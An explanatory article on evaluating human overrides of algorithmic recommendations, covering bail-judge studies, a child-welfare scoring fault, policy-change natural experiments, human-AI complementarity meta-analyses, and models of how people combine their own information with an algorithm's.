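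Whether this matters depends on how the hospital values harm. If it cares only about how many patients do well, the average is enough, and the overrides are worth 50 extra good outcomes in both columns. But suppose it considers harming a patient who would have recovered at home to be three times as bad as failing to help one who needed admission. The overrides are then worth 50 in the first column and 100 − 3 × 50 = −50 in the second, so the same trial result would support keeping them in the first case and stopping them in the second. Imai and colleagues can evaluate decisions without knowing how many people are in each group because their restriction on costs excludes this kind of preference.

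## Natural experiments: judges, score errors and policy changes

A hospital that can't run a trial may already have something close to one in its records. Suppose a rota decides which doctor sees each patient, and one doctor always follows the algorithm, so she sends home every patient with the record in the hospital example. The rota doesn't depend on how ill patients are, so hers are comparable with the other doctors'. If 82% of her patients with that record do well, that figure is the missing average a trial would have supplied, and the other doctors' overrides have an effect of +25 points.

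In a natural experiment, ordinary events vary a decision for reasons unrelated to the cases. When a rota assigns cases to decision-makers regardless of the cases' features, the assignment is quasi-random. Software faults and policy changes can also create useful variation, though usually with more complications.

### Lenient and strict judges

Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) and Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used differences between judges to deal with selective labels. Suppose a rota assigns 100 defendants to a lenient judge and 100 to a strict one. The lenient judge releases 90, and 18 of them engage in misconduct. The strict judge releases 80, and 14 of them engage in misconduct.

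An analyst can take the 90 people the lenient judge released, whose behaviour the court has observed, and let an algorithm pick ten more to detain. If 6 of those ten engaged in misconduct, 12 of the remaining 80 did. The algorithm would then match the strict judge's release rate with two fewer cases of misconduct, and the analyst would not have to guess how a detained person would have behaved. However, this tests only how well the algorithm picks additional people to detain, because the ten whom the lenient judge detained stay in jail.

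According to Angelova and colleagues, Kleinberg and colleagues showed that algorithms can substantially outperform bail judges who work without algorithmic help. That finding doesn't establish how well judges do when they have an algorithm and override it.

### A city with 62 judges

Angelova and colleagues studied that question in a large mid-Atlantic city. The figures here come from their 2023 working paper. The *Review of Economic Studies* published the study in 2025, and the headline results in the published abstract are the same.

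The sample covers 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020, with 27,503 defendants and 62 judges. The city's tool gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of committing a new crime. It recommends detention when the new-crime score is 6, as it is in about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release, or 18% overall.

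Judges usually made up their minds before the hearing, from a written report. The report contained the scores, the recommendation, and facts that the tool doesn't use, such as a description of the charges, whether the defendant was homeless, and a pretrial officer's concerns. The hearing was by video and generally took less than five minutes.

To separate skill from strictness, Angelova and colleagues set the tool's cut-off so that it would release the same share of defendants as the judge, then compare the two misconduct rates. Only the judge's rate can be calculated directly from the records, because the judge detained some of the people the tool would have released.

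### Recovering the missing rate

The rota helps because defendants below any given cut-off are, on average, equally risky whichever judge they get. A judge who released all of them would reveal their average risk, which is also the tool's misconduct rate at that cut-off. This holds whether she is lenient with everybody or agrees with the tool about these defendants.

Often no judge releases quite everybody, so Angelova and colleagues extrapolate:

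1. They choose a cut-off and look only at defendants who score at or below it.
2. For each judge, they calculate the share of these defendants whom the judge released and the misconduct rate among those released.
3. They fit a straight line through the judges' results and extend it to a release rate of 100%. The value there is the estimated misconduct rate if the court released every defendant below the cut-off.
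4. They repeat this for other cut-offs and compare each judge with the tool at the matching release rate.

The hospital could do the same if no doctor always followed the algorithm. Suppose its usual doctors discharge 80% of patients, and 90% of those discharged do well. Another doctor discharges 90%, and 86% of those discharged do well. Extending a straight line through these two points gives 82% for a doctor who discharges everybody, which again implies an override effect of +25 points.

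In the bail data, the line for all defendants reaches a misconduct rate of 14.7% at full release, with a standard error of 1.0 point. The line for defendants whom the tool recommended releasing reaches 13.8%, with a standard error of 0.8 points.

### How the assumptions could fail

The method requires that the assignment of judges be unrelated to defendants' characteristics. A core group of the court's judges works the daytime shifts, and other judges cover nights, weekends and holidays. People arrested on a Saturday night may differ from those arrested on a Tuesday morning, so Angelova and colleagues adjusted for the shift and the period. After this adjustment, they found no sign that defendants differed systematically between judges, at least in their recorded characteristics.

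The extrapolation is harder to defend, because it can fail if lenient decision-makers are more or less skilled than strict ones. Suppose the hospital doctor who discharges 90% of her patients is unusually good at spotting who needs a bed, so that 89% of those she sends home do well. The extrapolated line then reaches 88% instead of the true 82%, and the estimated override effect is −5 points instead of +25, even though the rota worked perfectly.

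Something similar could affect the bail results. When judges have similar skill, misconduct rates normally rise with release rates because more lenient judges release riskier people, but this didn't happen among the 62 judges. Perhaps few of them could tell who was risky, or the lenient ones were better at it. Angelova and colleagues report that high-skill judges were spread evenly across release rates, but their measure of skill depends on the extrapolation.

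They therefore tried other methods. In one, they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cut-off and used best and worst cases for the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool. This method relies much less on extrapolation, because at the lower scores at least one judge generally released everybody. By contrast, bounds that ignore the rota altogether put that share anywhere from 0% to 98%.

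Many studies that use the assignment of judges also assume monotonicity, which here would mean that a lenient judge releases everyone a stricter judge would release. Angelova and colleagues don't need this assumption, and their data conflict with it, because judges with similar release rates had quite different misconduct rates.

The method also assumes that judges aim only to prevent misconduct. The law requires this, but judges may have other goals. When Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the tool. When they looked separately at groups defined by race, age, education and the seriousness of the charge, the share was at least 74% in every group. These checks make it less likely that other goals explain the result, although they can't rule out a goal that applies across all the recorded groups.

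Finally, the method treats release as a single decision, but judges attach conditions to it. If a judge orders drug treatment and it prevents a crime, the misconduct rate among defendants she releases falls even though she was no better at predicting risk. Angelova and colleagues also count defendants as released if they pay bail and detained if they don't, so when a judge sets the same bail for two equally risky people, their savings may determine who goes free.

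### Most judges did worse than the tool

| | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Average increase in the misconduct rate, compared with the tool at the same release rate | 2.4 points | 0.5 |
| Judges who did worse than the tool | 90% | 6.1 |
| Judges who did worse than releasing people at random | 69% | 14.1 |

Angelova and colleagues estimate that using the tool alone, at the judges' existing release rates, would prevent about 300 offences a year. A more sophisticated algorithm would have done slightly better than the city's tool and better than 95% of judges.

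The claim that most judges did worse than chance is less secure. Releasing people at random would produce the average misconduct rate of all defendants, which is the extrapolated 14.7%. The rate among the people judges released was 15.9%. Since judges released 83% of defendants, only about 9% of those they detained would have engaged in misconduct if released. But that number is very sensitive to the extrapolation. When Angelova and colleagues fitted a curve instead of a straight line, the estimated misconduct rate under full release was 13.5%, which would imply only about 2%. The 69% also has a standard error of 14.1 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 97%.

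Angelova and colleagues point out that releasing everybody would lower the misconduct rate among released defendants. It would also raise the number of cases of misconduct. Out of every 100 defendants, judges release 83, and 15.9% of those commit misconduct, which is about 13 cases. Releasing all 100 would lead to about 15.

The differences between judges seem to last. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. When a judge's earlier cases predicted a misconduct rate one point worse relative to the tool, the judge's rate in the later half was on average 0.69 points worse. Still, the estimates for individual judges are generally too noisy to show reliably which ones beat the tool. The 90% and 10% figures describe the judges as a group, after a correction for this noise.

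Nor do these results grade single overrides. Suppose a judge and the tool would each release 80 of 100 defendants but disagree about 20 of them:

| | Defendants | Would engage in misconduct if released |
|---|---|---|
| Only the judge releases | 10 | 4 |
| Only the tool releases | 10 | 2 |

The judge's choices lead to two more cases of misconduct, so her misconduct rate is 2.5 percentage points higher, close to the average in the study. But she was right about 8 of the 20 people, because 6 of those she released behaved well and 2 of those she detained wouldn't have. A court that banned her overrides would lose those 8 good decisions along with the 12 bad ones, and it couldn't use the study to identify the good ones.

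### Why some judges did better

To look for explanations, Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into high-skill and low-skill groups. They classed a judge as high-skill unless there was at least a 90% probability that she does worse than the tool, so some judges in that group probably do worse. On average, though, the high-skill group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points lower than the tool's, and the low-skill group's was 3.5 points higher.

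The high-skill and low-skill judges used the record in much the same way, overriding the tool for people with similar scores and histories. Angelova and colleagues also trained one model to imitate each group's decisions from the record alone. The two models performed almost identically, and both did slightly worse than the city's tool. But the high-skill judges did better than the model trained on their decisions, while the low-skill judges did worse than theirs.

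This is some of the best evidence that people can add something outside the record, and that they can also add noise. If a judge decides as her model would, she is using the record. Her departures from the model must come from something else, and for high-skill judges they helped. That might be because of better private information, but release conditions could also play a part. High-skill judges were 9 points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions on defendants with similar scores, and 13 points more likely to order supervision. Low-skill judges were 10 points more likely to set money bail.

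The written reports give some evidence about which private information helps. Low-skill judges were much less willing than high-skill judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact was particularly predictive of misconduct. They were more willing to release people with aggravating factors, which were predictive. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill ones put less weight on race and more on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

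Angelova and colleagues also found a source of overrides that has almost nothing to do with the defendant. After judges heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate in unrelated cases fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts. The additional people they detained were mainly those the tool recommended releasing. Release rates then returned to normal, which suggests that the judges were reacting to a shock rather than learning about risk.

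Low-skill judges accounted for the drop, with a fall of 5.6 points against a rise of 0.2 points for high-skill judges. Each figure has a standard error of 2.2, so the difference between the groups is only borderline significant. The effect was also concentrated among non-white defendants, whose release rate fell by 10 points.

Most of the judges' characteristics, including experience, gender and political affiliation, didn't predict performance. Former police officers were less likely to be in the high-skill group, but with only 62 judges and several characteristics tested, one such result could be due to chance.

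### Mistakes that private information can't explain

The comparison with a tool shows that a judge ranked defendants badly, but showing why takes further evidence. This is difficult because researchers know neither what decision-makers want nor what information they have, as Rambachan's 2022 draft explains. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan 2024) sets out conditions under which an analyst can establish that a decision-maker makes systematic prediction mistakes, and derives a statistical test.

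Mistakes can sometimes be identified without knowing either of those things, because some patterns of decisions don't fit any accurate use of information. Suppose a judge sees two groups of 100 defendants, A and B, whose records differ. She releases anyone whose risk she believes is below some threshold, which is the same for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 80 | 50 |
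| Released and engaged in misconduct | 32 (40%) | 2 (4%) |
| Detained | 20 | 50 |
| Would engage in misconduct if released, in the whole group | not needed | 10 of 100 |

The last figure comes from another judge, who gets comparable defendants from the rota and releases everybody in group B. So 8 of the 50 group B defendants the first judge detained, or 16%, would have engaged in misconduct if released.

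If her beliefs about risk were accurate, everyone she released would be below her threshold. The average risk of the people she released in group A would then be below it too, so the threshold would have to be above 40%. Everyone she detained would be at or above the threshold, so it could be no higher than 16%. No threshold meets both requirements, so she must be overestimating the risk in group B or underestimating it in group A.

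Private information can't explain the pattern if the judge used it accurately. It could explain why she released one person in group B and detained another, but the people she detained would still be riskier on average than the people she released in group A. Strictness can't explain the pattern either, because the contradiction arises whatever risk threshold she uses for detention.

However, different goals could also explain it. If the judge accepts more risk in group A because those defendants have young children at home, she has two thresholds and may have made no prediction mistake. So the conclusion depends on an assumption about which facts affect her beliefs about risk and which affect what she wants. This reasoning also misses many errors, because a judge could misread private information within both groups and still produce averages that fit a single threshold.

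Rambachan's estimates come from New York City, where judges decide on pretrial release according to whether they expect a defendant to miss court (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*). He estimates that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes about misconduct risk given defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This is consistent with the 90% in the mid-Atlantic city, because the 20% is the minimum share of judges whose decisions conflict with accurate predictions, while the 90% is the share who did worse than a particular tool.

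### A fault in a child-welfare score

Another kind of natural experiment occurs when an algorithm breaks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given each report a score from 1 to 20. If the tool predicts a high enough risk that the county will remove a child from home, a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

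The county later discovered that a technical fault had given the tool some wrong inputs, often zeros in place of a history, so workers sometimes saw scores that were too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared the workers' decisions with both the scores they saw and the corrected ones.

The workers' decisions followed the corrected scores more closely than the scores they had seen. Among reports with a displayed score from 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. Workers investigated 57% of children's cases when the tool wrongly required a supervisor's approval, compared with 66% of all cases where it displayed that requirement.

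Workers evidently did not follow the tool blindly, but these figures don't show that their overrides used context missing from the record. Workers could open the county's data system, which held the correct history. A worker who saw there that a family had been investigated five times could override a low score using information the tool should have had. The fault is therefore better evidence of how people cope with a broken algorithm than of whether they improve on a working one.

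The fault was also not random. A 2022 follow-up with the same main title, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*), used a regression to compare cases with similar corrected scores, allegations and workers. It covered 23,626 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. The odds of investigation were about 1.7 times as high for cases whose scores the fault had lowered as for correctly scored cases. If the fault had been random, we would expect workers to investigate those cases less often, or at most equally often.

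These cases were probably more serious in ways that even the corrected score didn't capture. Fogliato and colleagues could also partly predict the errors from features of the case. They conclude that the regression can show that workers didn't simply follow the displayed scores, but can't establish over-reliance on its own, because a real difference in risk could produce the same pattern.

The evidence on scores that were too high is weaker. Only 41 reports in the follow-up wrongly required a supervisor's approval. Workers appeared more likely to investigate them, and the investigations appeared less likely to lead to help for the family, but neither result was statistically significant at the study's 1% level.

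Both studies mainly measure overrides against the corrected score rather than the child's outcome. An override that moves a decision towards the corrected score is an improvement only if that score is a better guide to the child's needs. The researchers therefore also checked what happened after an investigation. In the follow-up, the odds that the county offered the family services or reopened an earlier case were about 2.8 times as high when the displayed score had been too low. This supports the workers' judgment, but the measure reflects another official's decision rather than the child's outcome, and it is available only for cases that workers chose to investigate. Angelova and colleagues likewise say that the 2020 study can't quantify how discretion affects accuracy.

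The follow-up also compared the workers' decisions with selection by the tool alone. Workers investigated 62% of reports involving Black children and 53% of other reports. If the same number of cases had been selected by the tool's displayed score, the rates would have been 66% and 51%, a gap of 15 points instead of 9. The workers' discretion reduced the disparity, but without data on the children's outcomes, we can't tell whether their decisions protected children better.

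### New recommendations with unchanged predictions

A policy change can separate a recommendation from a prediction, though the two usually arrive together. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied Kentucky, where bail judges already had access to predictions that classed each case as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 the state began recommending that judges not set money bail in low- and moderate-risk cases, while the method of calculating risk stayed the same.

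If judges use recommendations only for the information they contain, this change should have had no effect. Albright used the high-risk cases, for which the recommendation didn't change, as a comparison group. Decisions not to set money bail rose by about 50% in the low-risk and moderate-risk cases. She also compared cases just below and just above the cut-off for high risk, before and after the change, which removes other differences at the cut-off that existed before June 2011.

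The effect of the policy is harder to interpret because it also required judges to consider the predictions, which some may previously have ignored. Albright estimates that judges were already using them in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the rest, she attributes a 30% to 40% increase in lenient decisions to the recommendation itself, for cases near the cut-off. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no recorded risk factors, even though judges could have recognised them as low risk without an algorithm.

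Albright's explanation is that a judge who releases somebody on official advice is blamed less if that person then commits a crime. The results are consistent with this, but they may also fit other explanations, such as deference to the state's policy.

This matters for interpreting overrides, because a judge's decision to override may depend on who will take the blame, even if her beliefs stay the same. She may follow the algorithm without agreeing with its prediction. If she overrides it, she may have felt strongly, since overriding exposes her to more criticism.

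A policy change like this could also help measure the effect of bail, but only in cases where it changes the judge's decision. Suppose that judges set bail for 70 of 100 moderate-risk defendants before the change and 58 afterwards, and that misconduct rises from 14 cases to 17. If nothing else changed, releasing the 12 people whose treatment switched led to 3 more cases of misconduct. The other 58 bail decisions are now overrides, and the comparison doesn't measure their effect. Judges gave up the decisions they were most easily persuaded to change, so the remaining ones may have quite different effects.

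Other studies also find that recommendations influence decisions. Albright cites Hausman (2024), who found that release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by 50% after the agency removed recommendations to release. But the agency's predictions changed at the same time, so the study can't separate the effects of the two changes. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) used mistakes in the calculation of sentencing guidelines in Maryland. Fogliato and colleagues report that judges became more lenient when a recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly low, but tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high.

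### Why two bail studies seem to disagree

In the mid-Atlantic city, 90% of judges did worse than the tool, while in the Dane County trial the tool alone did worse than the judge. Both findings can be correct, because the studies were done in different places and make different comparisons.

The most important difference is the threshold. Angelova and colleagues adjust the tool's threshold to match each judge's release rate, while the Dane County analysis uses the recommendations unchanged. In the 948 cases where the Dane County judge saw a recommendation, the tool recommended cash bail in 335 (35%) and the judge imposed it in 243 (26%). The tool was stricter, and it did worse mainly because following it would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. A different threshold might have reduced that disadvantage.

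An invented example shows how far this can go. Of 100 defendants, 20 would engage in misconduct if released:

| | Released | Released and engage in misconduct | Detained needlessly | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 75 | 12 | 17 | 29 |
| Tool at its own threshold | 65 | 8 | 23 | 31 |
| Tool at the judge's release rate | 75 | 11 | 16 | 27 |

The judge's decisions lead to two fewer mistakes than the tool's actual recommendations would. But at the same release rate, the tool does better than the judge, with a misconduct rate of 14.7% against 16%. The first comparison is relevant to a court that has to use the recommendations as they stand, and the second to a court that can redesign them.

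When the judge and the tool release different shares of defendants, their ranking can also depend on how a study weighs misconduct against needless detention. In the example, the judge beats the tool's own threshold only if a needless detention counts more than two-thirds as much as a case of misconduct. At equal release rates, the weights don't affect the ranking, because fewer cases of misconduct also mean fewer needless detentions.

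The tools also differ. The mid-Atlantic city developed its tool on its own defendants and updated it several times, and its scores predicted misconduct almost as well as a more sophisticated algorithm did. The Public Safety Assessment is a general tool with weights based on 750,000 observations, and Albright says over 40 counties use it. A general tool may suit one county's defendants less well than a local one, but neither study tests this.

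The judges may also differ. Skill varied widely among the city's 62 judges, and a court staffed by judges like the best 10% of them could produce a result like Dane County's. The city's judges also usually decided from a written report without speaking to the defendant, so they had few chances to notice an unusual fact that the algorithm had missed.

The studies also define the decision differently. The Dane County analysis compares cash bail, whether or not the defendant pays it, with release without a deposit. Angelova and colleagues look at whether the defendant was actually released. The Dane County result also uses interim data, while theirs depends on extrapolation.

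Researchers could test how much of the disagreement comes from thresholds by adjusting the Public Safety Assessment's threshold so that it recommends release without a deposit as often as the Dane County judge grants it, and comparing the two. If the tool then did better, its original threshold would have been the problem. If the judge still did better, the cause would more likely be the tool's predictions or what the judge knew.

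## When people add value beyond a model

The two bail studies seem to reach different conclusions about whether judges do better than a tool. A court might also want to know whether judges do better with the tool than without it. Complementarity requires a person using an algorithm to do better than either the person or the algorithm alone.

If m is 100 in the invented hospital, 87% of patients do well under the team, and 82% would do well under the algorithm alone. The hospital should still switch the algorithm off if 89% would do well under doctors who never saw a recommendation, but its records contain only the 87%.

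### Tasks with known answers

Laboratory studies can measure all three figures. Researchers choose cases with known answers, such as photographs of birds whose species has been identified. They have some participants work alone and others with the algorithm, and run the algorithm by itself on the same cases. A participant's answer doesn't change the bird's species, so no outcomes are missing.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that used the same interface and the same pool of participants for several tasks. These are the results for two of them:

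| | Spotting fake hotel reviews | Classifying birds |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 55% correct | 81% correct |
| Algorithm alone | 73% | 73% |
| Team | 69% | 90% |
| Team compared with people alone | +14 points | +9 points |
| Team compared with algorithm alone | −4 points | +17 points |

The algorithm helped people in both tasks, but only the bird task showed people and the algorithm doing better together than either did alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

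A rough calculation fits this explanation. Suppose the people's mistakes were unrelated to the algorithm's, and the team was right whenever both were right and wrong whenever both were wrong. Exactly one of the two would then be right on about 48% of the hotel reviews and 36% of the birds. To get the results in the table, people must have chosen correctly on about 60% of those hotel reviews, compared with 69% if they had always followed the algorithm. On those birds, they must have chosen correctly about 86% of the time, compared with 61% if they had always trusted themselves.

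However, laboratory studies leave out important features of real overrides. Participants usually have only the information that the researchers show them, so they can rarely notice a decisive fact that the model lacks. Nobody goes to jail, dies or gets blamed because of a wrong answer. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks, procedures and participants in these studies may not be representative of how people use AI in practice. These differences could bias the results in either direction. Participants without private context lack one of the best reasons to override, but they may also think about each case more carefully than a doctor with a full waiting room.

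### The 2024 baseline

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, with a small correction for sample size.

On average, teams did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, this means that the average team did better than about 74% of people working alone. But teams did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and the size of the gain or loss depended on the setting:

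| Team compared with the better of person and AI | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People were better alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Decision tasks (choosing from a fixed set of options) | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks (such as writing a text) | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |

In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The team's gain over the algorithm alone equals the override rate times the average effect of an override, so a team that does worse than the algorithm must be making overrides that are harmful on average. Where the AI alone outperformed people alone, people's overrides therefore typically did more harm than good, even though those people made much better decisions with the AI than without it. Overrides typically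 helped where people alone outperformed the AI.

A hospital would struggle to apply this rule, because it would first have to find out whether its doctors or its algorithm did better alone. The studies also differed in many other ways, so relative skill may not explain the whole contrast.

Comparing a team with whichever of the person or the AI scored higher alone is also slightly unfair to the team. If the two are about equally good, luck probably raised the higher score a little, and the team has to beat that score.

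Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference to complementarity. McLaughlin and Spiess cite an earlier review by Hemmer and colleagues (2021), which identified 53 articles that measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two as a team. The team did best in only 16.

### Results with generative AI

Most of the AI systems in the 2024 meta-analysis made predictions or classified things. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered experiments with generative AI, such as large language models. AI agents searched for papers, chose which to include and extracted the results, and they repeat the process as new studies come out.

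| | 2024 meta-analysis | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Team compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Effect sizes behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

The overall pattern hasn't changed, although the two sets have few studies in common. The confidence intervals overlap, so the drop from −0.23 to −0.35 is not good evidence that complementarity has become rarer. Without the experiments the researchers flagged as outliers, the newer figure is −0.20.

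Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes in the update come from experiments that tested the AI alone. Most research on generative AI therefore shows whether people do better with it, but not whether they improve on what it does alone. Peer review also takes time, so many of the papers probably tested models that developers have since replaced.

Some of the conditions look different in the newer studies. In 2024, explanations made no significant difference, and only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. In the update, teams with some division of labor did better relative to both people alone and the better of person or AI alone. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for the number of comparisons, and the factors overlap, so a study that divided the labor may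 also have used a different kind of task, for example.

There are two other reasons for caution. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The researchers themselves also checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. An auditing agent built on another developer's model agreed with 83% of the decisions on which papers to include, and it found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes for the 30 papers whose data it checked.

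### Learning when to override

The negative results may partly reflect how researchers run these experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis. A typical study gave people 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on their answers. Only 10 of the 74 had a condition in which participants learned the right answer after each case.

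| | Team compared with the better of person and AI | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | +0.12 | −0.28 to +0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

A plausible reason is that an explanation helps only if people can find out when the AI's reasoning is wrong. But the last row is based on 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. None of the experiments randomly varied whether people got feedback, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do.

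Even if feedback works in the laboratory, people who override algorithms at work often can't get it, because they never see what would have happened if they had followed the recommendation. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) cites a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan (2022) of someone who gradually learns how accurate an AI is. She can override the AI whenever she likes and never deliberately tests it, so she may never discover whether she or the AI is better.

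### Averaging instead of adding

People may also combine their own information with the algorithm's in the wrong way. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, studied a habit they call naïve advice weighting, in which a person takes a weighted average of her prediction and the algorithm's, using the same weights every time.

Suppose a shop manager expects ordinary demand for two products to be 80 units each, when it is really 100. The algorithm predicts ordinary demand correctly. The manager also knows that a rival shop is closing, which will add 40 sales for one of the products.

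| | Product affected by the closure | Other product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's prediction | 100 | 100 |
| Manager's own prediction | 80 + 40 = 120 | 80 |
| Equal-weight average | 110 | 90 |
| Algorithm's prediction plus her private information | 140 | 100 |
| Actual demand | 140 | 100 |

Averaging brings her too close to the algorithm when she has private information and not close enough when she doesn't. Changing the weight can't solve this. If she gives the algorithm full weight, she gets the second product right but misses the effect of the closure. If she ignores the algorithm, she underestimates both products by 20.

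In online experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues, participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. They tended to average their own predictions with the algorithm's, which raised their error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling people which features the algorithm used reduced error by 25%, even when they weren't told how it combined those features. In a third, encouraging people to stop averaging and depart from the algorithm only because of their private information reduced error by 34%.

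These results suggest that people can have useful private information and still waste much of it, so it may help to ask for that information differently. Chen and colleagues describe work by Ibrahim and colleagues (2021) on predicting how long operations will take. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest asking experts how much to adjust for information the algorithm lacks, rather than asking for a complete forecast, and feeding that adjustment into the algorithm.

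### Radiologists and shared evidence

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that varied whether professional radiologists received AI predictions and whether they received contextual information that the AI didn't have. The contextual information improved their performance, but on average the AI predictions did not.

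The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own information. If a radiologist and an AI both base their assessments on the same shadow in an image, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate information, but a radiologist who treats the two assessments as independent will count the shadow twice.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is best to give each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with the AI's help. The experiment ran from January to May 2022, according to its registration (Agarwal 2023, *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence*), so the AI predictions behind that conclusion are now several years old. A more accurate AI would change which cases should go to whom, and one that also had the contextual information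 might reduce the need for radiologists.

### How double-counting can cancel the benefit

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* models this mistake mathematically. In one example, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of people who have it and 1% of those who don't. After one flag, the chance that the patient has the disease is 6.5%. If the doctor and the AI use separate evidence and both flag the patient, the chance is 83%. But if the AI's flag only repeats what the doctor already saw, the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who doesn't realise this could treat a patient who is very likely healthy.

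In the main model, a person and an AI estimate a number, such as how many days a patient will take to recover. Each has some evidence, and the model calls the amount of evidence τ (tau): τ_H for the person, τ_A for the AI and τ₀ for what everybody knew beforehand. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If the person treats all the AI's evidence as new, the average squared errors are:

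- Person alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_H)
- AI alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_A)
- Person with the AI: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The last term is the cost of overlap. Here are the errors when τ₀ and τ_H are both 1, so that the person alone has an error of 0.500:

| AI's evidence compared with the person's | AI alone | Person with AI, 25% overlap | Person with AI, 60% overlap | Person with AI, 80% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
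| A quarter as much | 0.800 | 0.469 | 0.504 | 0.523 |
| The same amount | 0.500 | 0.389 | 0.467 | 0.511 |
| A quarter more | 0.444 | 0.367 | 0.450 | 0.497 |

With 25% overlap, the person and the AI together do best in every row. The AI alone would do better only if it had more than about 2.6 times as much evidence as the person.

When the person's and the AI's evidence overlap by 60%, a weak AI makes the person do worse, because she mostly counts her own evidence again. The two together do better than either alone when the AI has between 0.4 and about 1.2 times as much evidence as she does. Above that, the AI does better alone.

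With 80% overlap, working together is never best. The hospital should use the person until the AI has more evidence than she does, and then use the AI. In general, complementarity is possible only if:

λ < 1/2 + τ_H/[2(τ₀ + τ_H)]

With these numbers, the limit is 75%.

The framework also implies that automation eventually becomes the best option if AI keeps improving and people keep double-counting. But someone who combined the evidence correctly would never do worse with the AI than without it, and she would still add something to a very good AI as long as she had evidence of her own. If some of the important evidence never reaches the AI, such as what a doctor notices at the bedside, the AI may not improve enough to pass the threshold. Future research still needs to measure the overlap in real workplaces.

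A formula, rather than the person, could combine the two predictions. Berger and colleagues say that complementarity is well documented when researchers combine independent human and AI judgments statistically. But a formula needs data on how the two relate. The framework cites a theorem by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) that, without such data, no method of combining predictions is guaranteed to outperform both, except under restrictive conditions. An analyst who knew only the average accuracy of the doctors and of the algorithm would lack that data.

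### Guardrails and the amount of data

Sometimes people override an algorithm only when its answer seems unreasonable. Chen and colleagues model a petrol station manager who uses pricing software but sets a cap. If the software recommends $5.10 a gallon and her cap is $5.00, she charges $5.00. The final price is the lower of the two:

final price = min(algorithm's price, cap)

The cap becomes less useful as the algorithm gets more data. Suppose the best price is $5.00 and the algorithm is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. The table shows how far the final price is from the best one, on average:

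| | No cap | Cap of $5.20 | Cap of $4.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little data (algorithm is off by 40 cents) | 40 cents | 30 cents | 22.5 cents |
| Plenty of data (algorithm is off by 2 cents) | 2 cents | 2 cents | 5 cents |

Both caps prevent some bad mistakes when there is little data. With plenty of data, the higher cap never takes effect and the lower one does harm. Chen and colleagues show that this generally happens if the algorithm approaches the best answer as data accumulate and the person's rule doesn't improve.

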